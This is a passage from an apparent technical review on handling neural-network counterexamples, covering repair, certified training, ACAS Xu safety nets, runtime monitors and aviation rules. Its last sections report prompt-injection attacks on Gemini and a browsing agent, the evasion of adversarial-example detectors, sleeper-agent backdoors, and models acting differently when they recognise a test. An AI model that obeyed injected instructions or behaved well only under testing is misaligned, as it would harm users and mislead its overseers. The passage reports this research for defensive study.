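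The method has to list every corner of a region, so it can't handle the usual robustness regions for images. A box around a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^3072 corners. Tao and colleagues used simpler regions, such as all the blends of seven rotated copies of one foggy image of an 8. Repairing five of these regions took 59 seconds and didn't lower accuracy on ordinary digits. Accuracy on other foggy, rotated 8s rose from 36.5% to about 97.5%.

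A guarantee for a finite list of inputs is worth little by itself. Tao and colleagues point out that a lookup table can provide one instantly by storing the right answer for each listed image. The table has no side effects, but it doesn't help with any other image. In their tests, REASSURE, an earlier repair method that attaches a small correcting network to each faulty linear piece, was almost as narrow and left accuracy on other foggy digits unchanged. Repairing 500 pieces increased one network from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and classifying a single image then took a minute.

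Changing a network's existing weights helps with inputs similar to the repaired ones but risks new errors on unrelated ones. Tao and colleagues corrected 50 misclassified photographs in each of two large ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy on the 50,000 standard validation images fell by 1.33 percentage points for one classifier and 0.72 for the other, a net loss of about 665 and 360 correctly classified images. Such a repair makes sense only if the 50 photographs matter far more than typical images, or if it also fixes many similar failures.

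### Newer repair methods

Researchers have since extended guaranteed repair to other networks and properties. Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, guarantee the correct label for a chosen set of images without changing the network's architecture. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies guaranteed repair to fairness.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trains small corrections, called patches, using bounds that a verification method computes for the region around an input. When an adversarial example lies outside every known region, the program may choose the wrong patch, which can make the repaired network perform worse.

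Other methods give up the proof so that they can handle a wider range of networks. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that methods with guarantees often struggle with larger networks. Their method estimates how much each layer and unit contributes to a failure, then changes only the units that seem most responsible, by trying many combinations of weights and building on the best. In their tests on hidden triggers, adversarial examples and unfair decisions, accuracy usually fell by less than 2%. But the method doesn't prove that no failures remain, so a developer has to search the repaired network for them again, as after fine-tuning.

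### Training a network to be easy to verify

Certified training is meant to produce a network that needs no repair. It resembles adversarial training, but it computes a bound on the loss over the whole region instead of searching for the worst input with PGD. Gowal and colleagues did this in 2018 with interval bound propagation. At each training step, the program computes the highest loss that the interval bounds allow and adjusts the weights to lower it. The bounds can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it, so if the correct label stays ahead of the others even in the worst case they allow, the network is robust around that image.

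Training on a bound that overestimates the worst case changes the network more than necessary. In the example network, the interval bound on y is b − 1, so training on it would raise b from −0.1 to 1, although b = 0 is enough. CROWN's tighter bound is b − 0.5, which would require b = 0.5. Either change would shift every output in the square by far more than the 0.1 needed, including outputs that were already acceptable. In a real network, training can also change the other weights to make the bounds tighter, but this limits the functions the network can learn.

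Making an image classifier provably robust can greatly reduce its accuracy. For the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier that classifies 57.19% of ordinary images correctly. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255, meaning the share of images that it classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, is 35.49%. The leading adversarially trained model at the same radius classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28% under attack.

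The two robustness figures aren't equivalent, because a stronger attack could lower the 75.28% and a stronger verifier could raise the 35.49%. But the certified network is clearly worse on ordinary images, misclassifying about 43 in 100, compared with 6 for the adversarially trained one. Few people would accept that error rate in a general image classifier, though a proof might justify some loss of accuracy in a narrower task where ordinary accuracy stays high.

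Even networks trained for verification can be hard to verify. For this benchmark, 2,994 of 60,000 checks, about 5%, ran out of time. One reason is that newer training methods no longer bound the entire region. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) uses PGD to find a bad input and computes bounds only for a small box around it. This reduces the overestimate and improves accuracy, but a low training loss then proves nothing about the rest of the region, so a slower verifier has to complete the proof after training.

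### Controllers with a proof

A proof about one aircraft advisory doesn't show what happens after the aircraft turns. For some controllers, though, researchers can prove a property of a single step that guarantees safety over all later steps.

Suppose a machine is at position x and its target is at 0. At each step it moves to 1.5·x + u, where u is a network's command, so without control it drifts away from the target. The property to prove is that for every x between −1 and 1, the machine's new distance from the target is at most 90% of the old one. If this holds, a machine that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, so the property applies at every later step. After 50 steps, its distance is at most 0.9^50 of the starting distance, or about 0.5%.

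The controller u = −ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(−x) works for positive x, because the new position is 0.5·x. But from x = −0.5 the machine moves to −0.75 + 0.2 = −0.55, which is further from 0. A falsifier would find this counterexample at once. Raising 0.4 to 0.6 makes the new position −0.45, exactly 90% of the old distance, and also repairs every other negative x.

For a pendulum or a drone, the distance to the target may have to increase before it shrinks. Researchers therefore train a second network to compute a different measure, called a Lyapunov function, that falls at every step. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains the controller and this second network together. A PGD search repeatedly looks for states where the measure doesn't fall, and training corrects the networks' behavior at those states. Verification, which is slow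 and uses bound propagation and branch and bound, runs only at the end. It proves that the system reaches its target from any starting point in a stated set.

The 2026 competition also included Cersyve, a benchmark from a project on safe control. In that project, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to identify states from which a system can remain safe indefinitely. They began with ordinary training, then added counterexamples from a falsifier, and finally used counterexamples from a verifier. They obtained verified networks for all nine of their control tasks.

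These methods need equations for how the system moves. For requirements that are harder to express, such as whether a robot will hit an obstacle, *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) proposes using a learned model to predict what the network's commands will do. The repair can then adjust the controller until the predictions are safe, but it is only as reliable as those predictions. Proofs based on equations have a similar weakness, since a verified controller can still fail because of a gust of wind or a worn motor that the equations leave out.

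## What can be done with a counterexample without retraining?

Changing a network's weights can cause new failures, and earlier proofs about the network no longer apply. Developers may therefore prefer to leave the weights unchanged. They can hand dangerous inputs to another program, correct bad outputs, restrict where the network operates, or stop using the network. They can also keep the counterexample as a test for later versions.

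### Mapping all the failing inputs

A single counterexample reveals little about how far the failures extend, but some tools compute the whole set of failing inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe backward analysis, which starts from a set of outputs and works back to the inputs that produce them. Other tools propagate an input region forward through the network exactly, and researchers have used one of these to construct complete sets of counterexamples for ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

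For the two-unit example network with b = −0.1, the map is easy to draw:

- Where x1 ≥ x2, y = 2·x2 − 0.1, so the network fails if x2 < 0.05.
- Where x1 < x2, y = x1 + x2 − 0.1, so it fails if x1 + x2 < 0.1.

The failures form a strip along the bottom edge and a small triangle beside the corner (0, 0), which together cover 5.125% of the square. Computing such a share is called quantitative verification. Exact maps become computationally demanding for the same reason complete proofs do.

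### Handing unproved inputs to a fallback

A method that takes less computation is to divide the region into boxes, verify each box, and use the network only in the boxes that pass. A trusted fallback program handles the rest. "Unknown" results are still useful, because they show which other boxes to send to the fallback.

Suppose we cut the example square into 100 boxes with sides of 0.1. A complete verifier proves the 90 boxes above x2 = 0.1 and finds a counterexample in each of the other ten. The fallback then handles 10% of the square, although the network would have been right on almost half of that. With sides of 0.05, the fallback handles only 21 of 400 boxes, or 5.25% of the square, but the verifier must check four times as many boxes.

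The aircraft networks already have a trusted fallback, the lookup table they were meant to replace. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) describes a hybrid that keeps only the parts of the table it needs. Before each advisory, a check module finds the box that contains the current state. If that box is on the list of failures, the advisory comes from the stored part of the table, called the safety net. Otherwise, it comes from the network.

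A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it also appears at one of the box's corners in the table. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so passing means the network agrees with the table throughout. In the others, the network can switch between the corner advisories anywhere inside the box and still pass.

The team first ran DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, which took about 15 minutes per network design. They then ran two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly couldn't verify, which took another 48 to 63 hours.

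Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, summarise the results for the two best designs:

| Network design | Agreement with the table | Size of the networks | Size of the table extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of equal width | 95.4% | 122 MB | 162 kB |
| Layers of decreasing width | 95.8% | 218 MB | 39 kB |

The full table takes about 4 GB, so the saving is large, but the network sizes look too high. The equal-width design has six hidden layers of 50 units, with a total of 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes per parameter, 45 such networks would take 2.4 MB, consistent with the under 3 MB that Katz and colleagues reported for networks of this shape.

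The extracts are small partly because they cover little of the problem. Damour and colleagues verified 304,000 boxes, all with the two aircraft at fixed speeds and already at the same altitude. Covering every speed would take 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. If the extra boxes were no harder to verify, the complete solvers would need at least eight months on the same equipment, and the larger extract would grow to about 20 MB, still far less than 4 GB. The team argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case "most of the time", which is a sensible reason to start with them but not a guarantee for other speeds.

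### Storing every exception

Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, built a simpler safety net for two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. One system gives advisories to turn, and the other gives advisories to climb or descend. Both have tables with a finite number of entries, so the team ran the networks on every entry and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong.

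The networks gave the right advisory for 99.65% of the entries in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the exceptions included, the horizontal system took up 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 222.83 MiB. The exceptions account for 99.4% of the vertical system's memory because each one is stored with its coordinates.

These safety nets are correct at every grid point by construction, but an aircraft is rarely exactly at one. The program rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point, and the guarantee doesn't establish that the answer there is also suitable for the actual state. The original tables interpolate between grid points, and Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between them.

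Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with at least 4 GiB for a full table. But their experiment is weaker evidence that the method saves memory than it is for the guarantee, because their simplified tables are small enough to store directly. At one byte per advisory, the horizontal system's 2.15 million entries would need 2.05 MiB, less than half as much as the safety net, and the vertical system's 36.5 million entries would need 34.8 MiB. The team estimate that better encoding could shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. They also note that a full-scale ACAS Xu would have around 10,000 times as many states per network, so compression might be worthwhile there.

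### Correcting the output

A developer with no fallback can add a final step that enforces the property. For the example network, this step could replace y with max(y, 0). The property then holds for every input, and acceptable outputs don't change.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) applies this idea to networks with several scores. The added step checks the scores against the safety rules and reorders them if they break one. Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated at least one of their rules after ordinary training. With the correction, all 45 satisfy their rules, because every input has at least one order of the scores that satisfies them.

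However, an output can obey the rules and still be wrong. If a rule forbids "clear of conflict", the correction must replace it with another advisory, but the rule may not specify whether to turn left or right.

The method is also limited to properties that a program can check while the system is running. The aircraft rules qualify because they refer to measured distances, angles and speeds. Local robustness usually doesn't qualify, because it compares an altered image with the original. A program that receives only the altered image can't determine what the label should have been.

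### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the inputs or the network's internal values and raises an alarm when they look risky. It can err by stopping the network on an input the network would have handled correctly (a false alarm) or by letting a failure through (a miss).

The most direct design stores known failures and flags any input close to one. If a monitor for the example network stores the counterexample (0.5, 0.01) and flags everything within 0.1 of it in both coordinates, it flags 2.2% of the square but catches only about 20% of the failing inputs, and more than half of its alarms are false. If it stores five failures, with x2 = 0.01 and x1 = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, it catches every failing input and raises false alarms on 6.2% of the safe ones.

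Five points are enough here because the network has only two inputs. An image classifier has thousands, so the neighbourhoods of a few hundred stored failures cover almost none of the possible images. Monitors for image classifiers therefore tend to look for more general signs that the classifier may fail.

Feature squeezing, for example, runs the network on an image and on simplified copies of it, such as blurred copies or ones with fewer colours, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Weilin Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) reported in *Feature Squeezing* that it caught about 98% of adversarial handwritten digits and 85% of adversarial photographs, and wrongly flagged around 5% of ordinary images.

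A false-alarm rate of 5% can be too high when attacks are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 is adversarial, then in 100,000 photographs the monitor would catch 85 of the 100 adversarial ones. It would also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so around 98% of its alarms would be false. That may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a slower check, but not if it makes a car brake.

These figures also assume that the attacker ignores the monitor. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) searched for inputs that fooled both the network and the detector, and defeated all ten detectors they studied. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) defeated feature squeezing, another detection method, in the same way. A monitor is more useful against failures with accidental causes, such as a dirty lens or unfamiliar weather. *CoDANN II*, a report by the avionics company Daedalean and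 Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, includes runtime monitoring in its analysis of a system that detects other aircraft visually.

### Restricting the operating conditions

If the failures share a recognisable condition, developers can exclude it from the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is designed for. For the example network, requiring x2 ≥ 0.1 would exclude every failure, but also some safe inputs.

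A restriction helps only if someone can tell when it applies. The experimental taxiing system that Fremont and colleagues studied did badly in early-morning light, and an operator could ban its use then. It also veered off where another runway crosses, which the aircraft reaches while already moving, so a pilot or another program would need enough time to take over before that point.

Developers also need to search again inside the new limits. They chose those limits to exclude the failures they had found, so the absence of known failures inside them is partly a result of that choice. Each exclusion makes the system less useful, and after enough exclusions a conventional program may do the job better.

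The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants about the boundaries of a system's intended domain and what the system should not be used for. They can also ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. A counterexample can help answer all these questions if the developers recorded the conditions that produced it.

### Correcting the property

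Sometimes the network's behaviour is acceptable and the property is wrong, as with the aircraft rule that Katz and colleagues found too strict. Rewriting the property is then the right response, but it is also an easy way to hide a real failure. A careful developer would record why the old version was wrong, ask someone who didn't build the network to approve the new one, and rerun any proof that relied on the old version.

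A larger correction is to replace the whole set of properties. Damour and colleagues thought the ten properties written by Katz and colleagues were inadequate for certification, partly because they had no explicit link to the official standard for collision avoidance. They instead used agreement with the standard's own lookup table as the criterion. This gives a definite answer for every state in the table, but it also preserves any mistakes the table contains.

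### Deciding not to deploy the network

The failures may also show that a network is the wrong tool. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) compared five of the standard aircraft networks with the lookup tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was to turn.

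An overall average hides this difference because "clear of conflict" is the right answer in most states. Some disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one, but a safety net would still have to store them all as exceptions. Boniol and colleagues object that this uses up part of the memory saved and complicates the system.

They propose compressing the table exactly, without a network. They write each state as 30 binary digits and encode the advisories in a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about those digits. Many paths through the chart end in identical sequences of questions, so the diagram stores each sequence only once. For a table with nearly 90 million states, the first diagram had 902,180 questions, and a better order of digits reduced this to 483,638.

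The diagram gives exactly the table's advisory for every state, so there are no approximation errors to find or repair. This is a strong argument against using a network for this task. The argument doesn't apply to tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where nobody has a table of correct answers to compress.

### Keeping counterexamples as tests

Developers can always save a counterexample and run every later version of the network on it. This takes almost no effort and shows whether an old fault has returned.

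It can't show that a whole class of faults is gone if the developers trained on that same example, because the network may have learned only that input and its close neighbours. The same applies to a monitor, which will catch every failure stored in it. Developers therefore need to hold some counterexamples back. (Christensen and colleagues could train and test on the same data because their tables contain every input that the guarantee covers.)

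Suppose a team finds 200 failures by altering 40 photographs, with five failures from each. If the team splits the failures at random into training and test halves, about 94 of the 100 test failures will share a photograph with at least one training failure. A network that learned to handle only the photographs in its training half would then pass about 94% of the test, despite being no better on any other photograph. If the team instead kept all the failures from each photograph in the same half, such a network would pass none of the test.

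The same problem arises with consecutive video frames, or with several failures from one simulated flight. Near-duplicates belong in the same half, even if they differ in thousands of pixel values.

The search method matters too. A network may learn to resist the kind of change that PGD typically makes while remaining vulnerable to others. Suppose that 150 of the 200 failures came from PGD and 50 from a black-box search. The team's records after training might look like this, with invented results:

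| Source of the failures | Photographs | Failures | Use | Still failing after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20 | 100 | Training | 0 |
| PGD, other photographs | 10 | 50 | Test | 5 |
| Black-box search | 10 | 50 | Test | 30 |

The first row shows only that the network learned its training examples. In the second row, 90% of the failures are gone, so the improvement extends to new photographs. But 60% of the black-box failures remain, which suggests that the network has mostly learned to resist PGD. The combined figure, 35 failures out of 100, would hide this difference.

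Even passing all 50 black-box failures would be weaker evidence than it looked. All 50 come from ten photographs, so they count as closer to ten independent tests than 50. They are also inputs that the old network failed on, so the pass rate doesn't measure how well the system will do on the inputs it receives in use.

Some of the improvement could also be accidental. Searches often stop just past the point where the label changes, so almost any further training may change the label back for a few of those inputs. The team can measure this effect by training a second copy for the same time without the counterexamples and running it on the same test half.

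If the team then trains on the 30 remaining black-box failures, those stop being a fair test as well. The team can keep them on the list of old faults to recheck, but will need failures from a new search to test the next version.

### What aviation guidance asks for in 2026

Aviation regulators and standards bodies are still writing their rules for neural networks. EASA published its current guidance, Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, in March 2024. As Christensen and colleagues explain, EASA asks developers to verify the trained model against its requirements, and to do so again for the version that will run on the aircraft. Developers also have to show that the model is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain, including edge cases.

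EASA published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The agency had also proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

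The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, treats a finished model like other software. A model must be correct to qualify, but it can still have open problem reports, which record known faults that remain when regulators approve the software.

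Under that draft, a counterexample doesn't automatically disqualify a network. Developers can fix the fault, or leave it if they document it and can justify the remaining risk. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. Neither the presentation nor EASA's 2026 summary for regulators explains how to divide counterexamples between training and testing, so developers would have to decide that themselves.

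The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a meeting scheduled for 7 December.

As of the seventh draft, the standard's first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic (those above level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels). Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, so the first edition may not apply to networks like those in ACAS Xu.

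## What happens to failures found in large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Many companies connect these models to email, web browsers and other software, so a model can fail by taking a wrong action as well as by giving a bad answer. Nobody can yet prove that such a model will behave acceptably on everything people might send it, so developers search for failures, train the model on the ones they find, and search again.

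### Why verifiers can't handle these models

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. At four bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, but the graphics processors that most teams chose for the competition had only 24 gigabytes of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that bound propagation needs even more memory than storing the parameters.

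Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. They are transformers, and the winning verifier did worse on two vision transformers than on VGG16, even though the transformers were much smaller. A language model also runs once for every token it writes, so a proof about a 500-token answer would have to cover 500 runs, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports one of the larger attempts, which aimed to show that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same top choice for the next token when its input changes slightly. GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible tokens, too many for this method to bound one by one. The method therefore compares the top choice directly with the leading candidates and, for the rest, uses a general limit on how fast scores can change. That limit is an estimate doubled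 for safety, and it could still be too low, so the result is weaker than a proof. The result also covers only a single token.

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need a region to check. For an image, the region can be every picture within a small distance of the original, but text has no equivalent. "The doctor is now available" and "The doctor is not available" differ by one letter and mean opposite things, while two requests with the same meaning may not share a single word. Listing every text isn't possible either, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. Even if it were, someone would have to decide which sequences mean the same thing.

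The allowed outputs are often just as hard to define. A program can check whether a model sent a particular passport number to a particular address. But no formula defines harmful medical advice, so a person or another model has to judge the answer.

### What a proof about sentences covers

The benchmark of sentence classifiers, safeNLP, is the closest the competition comes to verifying a language model. Its proofs cover only a small classifier with 128 hidden units and 4,226 weights and biases, which takes 30 numbers as input. They don't cover Sentence-BERT, the language model that turns each sentence into numbers.

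Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark's two sets of sentences. One concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The other concerns medical questions, where a bad answer could hurt someone. For each sentence in the class of interest, the designers generated rewordings by changing letters, words or the whole sentence. Each property requires the classifier to assign the correct class to every point in the smallest box around these rewordings.

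There are 1,080 such properties, and tools have 20 seconds for each. The two best tools settled all of them in 2026, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662 (61%), even though the designers had trained the classifiers on PGD examples from boxes of this kind.

Suppose each sentence is represented by two numbers instead of 30, and three rewordings of a question land at (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6). The smallest box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first number and from 0.3 to 0.7 in the second. A proof for this box guarantees the right class for all three rewordings and for any other that lands in the box, but it doesn't cover a fourth rewording at (0.6, 0.5).

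The box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. If one lands at (0.3, 0.4), the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch between geometry and meaning the embedding gap. They found such errors even in regions that a verifier had proved safe.

Counterexamples have a similar weakness. A verifier might report a failure at the corner (0.5, 0.3) even if no sentence produces those numbers. A human tester would then have nothing to read, and the 662 counterexamples can't be counted as 662 misunderstood sentences.

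A verified classifier could still be useful for deciding which questions reach a larger model. The proof would cover only the classifier's decisions for points in the box, not what the larger model writes afterwards.

### Red teaming

The usual way to look for failures in a language model is red teaming, a form of falsification in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave.

People are good at inventing situations that no program has tried, but they are slow. A second language model can write test requests by the thousand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to generate questions for another and a classifier to detect offensive replies, and found tens of thousands of them. Because the classifier makes mistakes, some reported failures will be false alarms and some real ones will be missed.

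A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, which makes its failures harder to confirm than those of an image classifier. The same request can fail once and then pass. If a request causes a failure 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that it will pass 20 retests even if nobody has fixed anything. It has to pass about 150 runs without a failure before a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. A developer who saves a failing request as a test therefore has to run it many times on each new version.

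### Training a filter on failures that people found

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with this cycle. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a filter for a program that continues stories. The program received three sentences and wrote a fourth. The filter was a language model with 304 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify text. It had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured, and a failure was any such continuation that it let through.

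The team trained a first version on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand to fool the filter.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the stories from the first round.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

The tool used the gradient to find the influential words, so the third round resembled PGD, except that a person chose each step and made sure the story still contained an injury.

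These rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 excerpts to the training data, but many of the excerpts weren't failures. Contractors submitted a handwritten story only if they believed it contained an injury, yet the people who labelled the stories afterwards found one in only 46% of them, and in 21% of the paraphrases. Skipping the labelling would have trained the filter to reject thousands of harmless stories.

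To make the comparison fair, the team removed one ordinary excerpt for every one they added, so each version of the filter trained on the same amount of data. They then timed contractors trying to fool the first and last versions:

| Filter | Average time without the tool | Average time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

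Training roughly doubled the effort needed, including for contractors working without the tool. But 26 minutes is still very little time for a motivated attacker.

The improvement didn't show up in ordinary tests. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the filter missed two or three of them. The filter was already so reliable on typical stories that even a test this large couldn't distinguish the versions. It was reliable partly because it was strict, rejecting about a quarter of harmless excerpts. A story program can write another sentence when that happens, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, but an assistant that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be much less useful.

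The failures that remained seemed milder. The worst of ten sampled from attacks on the first version described a character who had lost a hand, while the worst of ten from the last version only implied that someone's father had died. Only one researcher rated these samples, so the comparison is rough. When the researchers attacked the last version with the tool themselves, they also found failures that the contractors had missed, in which the injuries were more direct. Attacks that fooled the last version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the remaining faults had been there from the start.

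### Retraining Gemini

Companies now apply the same cycle to models that act for their users. These companies often worry most about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of new emails, and the model might follow instructions hidden in one of them and forward the others to a stranger.

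Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these injections. They attacked models in simulated conversations that contained invented private information, such as a passport number. An attack succeeded if the model used a tool to send that information to the attacker, and a program could check this exactly. They used three automated methods to search for attack texts, each of which had to work across many conversations.

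Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one method found a text that worked in more than 70% of test cases in every setting. An effective text cost less than $10 to produce. Newer models weren't automatically safer, and models that were better at following instructions were sometimes also easier to attack.

To build the training data, the team collected thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a response that ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked. They got these responses by adding a warning about private information to the model's prompt and discarding any response that still obeyed the attacker. They also used reinforcement learning.

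They then searched for new attacks on the retrained model. The table gives the share of test cases in which the best text from each method obtained a passport number:

| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
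| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Most of that drop came from Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens. The model was much less resistant to TAP and Actor-Critic, which produce ordinary sentences.

The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar. TAP's success rate fell by 46 percentage points for email but only 5 for the calendar, so the model had learned less about resisting this kind of attack in general than the email results suggest. Beam Search's success rate, however, fell most for the calendar. Because the same three methods supplied the attacks for both training and testing, the results don't measure how well the model would resist attacks from a different method.

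Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training on attacks. The evidence about side effects has the same problem. Shi and colleagues report that the retrained model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, and argue that this kind of training needn't make a model less useful. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the same model would have scored without the training.

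### Old attacks and new ones

Before searching for new attacks, Shi and colleagues ran 1,799 prompts containing texts optimised against Gemini 2.0, all using tools that were absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was. They found the calendar attack that still worked 94.6% of the time only because they searched again.

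A new search can also understate how vulnerable a model is. In an earlier experiment, the team put eight defences around Gemini 2.0 and attacked each with all three methods. In eight of the 24 combinations, reusing texts prepared against the undefended model worked better than searching with the defence in place. The team suspect that those defences had made the search harder without making the model safer, much as misleading gradients do in image classifiers. A careful developer would therefore run both kinds of test and use the result that is worse for the defence.

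The warning that the team also used to write the training responses was one of the most effective defences against new attacks on Gemini 2.0. In the calendar test, adding it to the prompt held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and reduced it from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Training had evidently not taught the model to behave as if the warning were always there. But the warning prohibits revealing private information, so it would also hinder a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues add that it may be less effective against attacks that take several steps.

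### Retraining OpenAI's browsing agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before choosing an attack, the attacking model could try versions of it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. This should help the company find weaknesses before other people do.

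In one test, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The automated attacker also found strategies that OpenAI's human red team had missed, and some of its attacks took dozens of steps.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model. But the company published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

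OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so it advises users to stay logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require, give the agent narrow instructions, and check each action it asks them to confirm. These precautions limit the damage from a successful attack, whether or not the developers have seen that attack before.

### Learning to recognise the test

A model trained on its failures might learn the intended rule, such as never sending private data to strangers, or it might learn to recognize tests and follow the rule only during them. A search for new attacks may not reveal the second outcome. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 40% of both tests and comparable real situations. If training lowers this to 2% in tests but only to 35% in real use, a developer who sees only the tests will think the problem is nearly gone.

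Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that training a language model on the failures found by red teaming can leave a hidden failure in place. They trained models to misbehave whenever a particular cue appeared in the prompt, then applied standard safety training, including red teaming followed by training on the failures it found. The models stopped misbehaving on the red team's prompts, which didn't contain the cue, but still misbehaved when it appeared. Training on the failures seemed to have taught the models to recognise the cue more precisely. The hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

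The researchers put the behaviour there on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that it would arise by itself. The type of cue also seems to matter. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) used news from after the model's training period as the cue, which is closer to how a model might tell testing from use. Ordinary safety training removed that behaviour more easily, at least in the fairly small models tested.

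In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied models without a hidden cue. They trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

But the trained models also mentioned more often, in their written reasoning, that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. The team therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of testing explained part of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how large that part might be.

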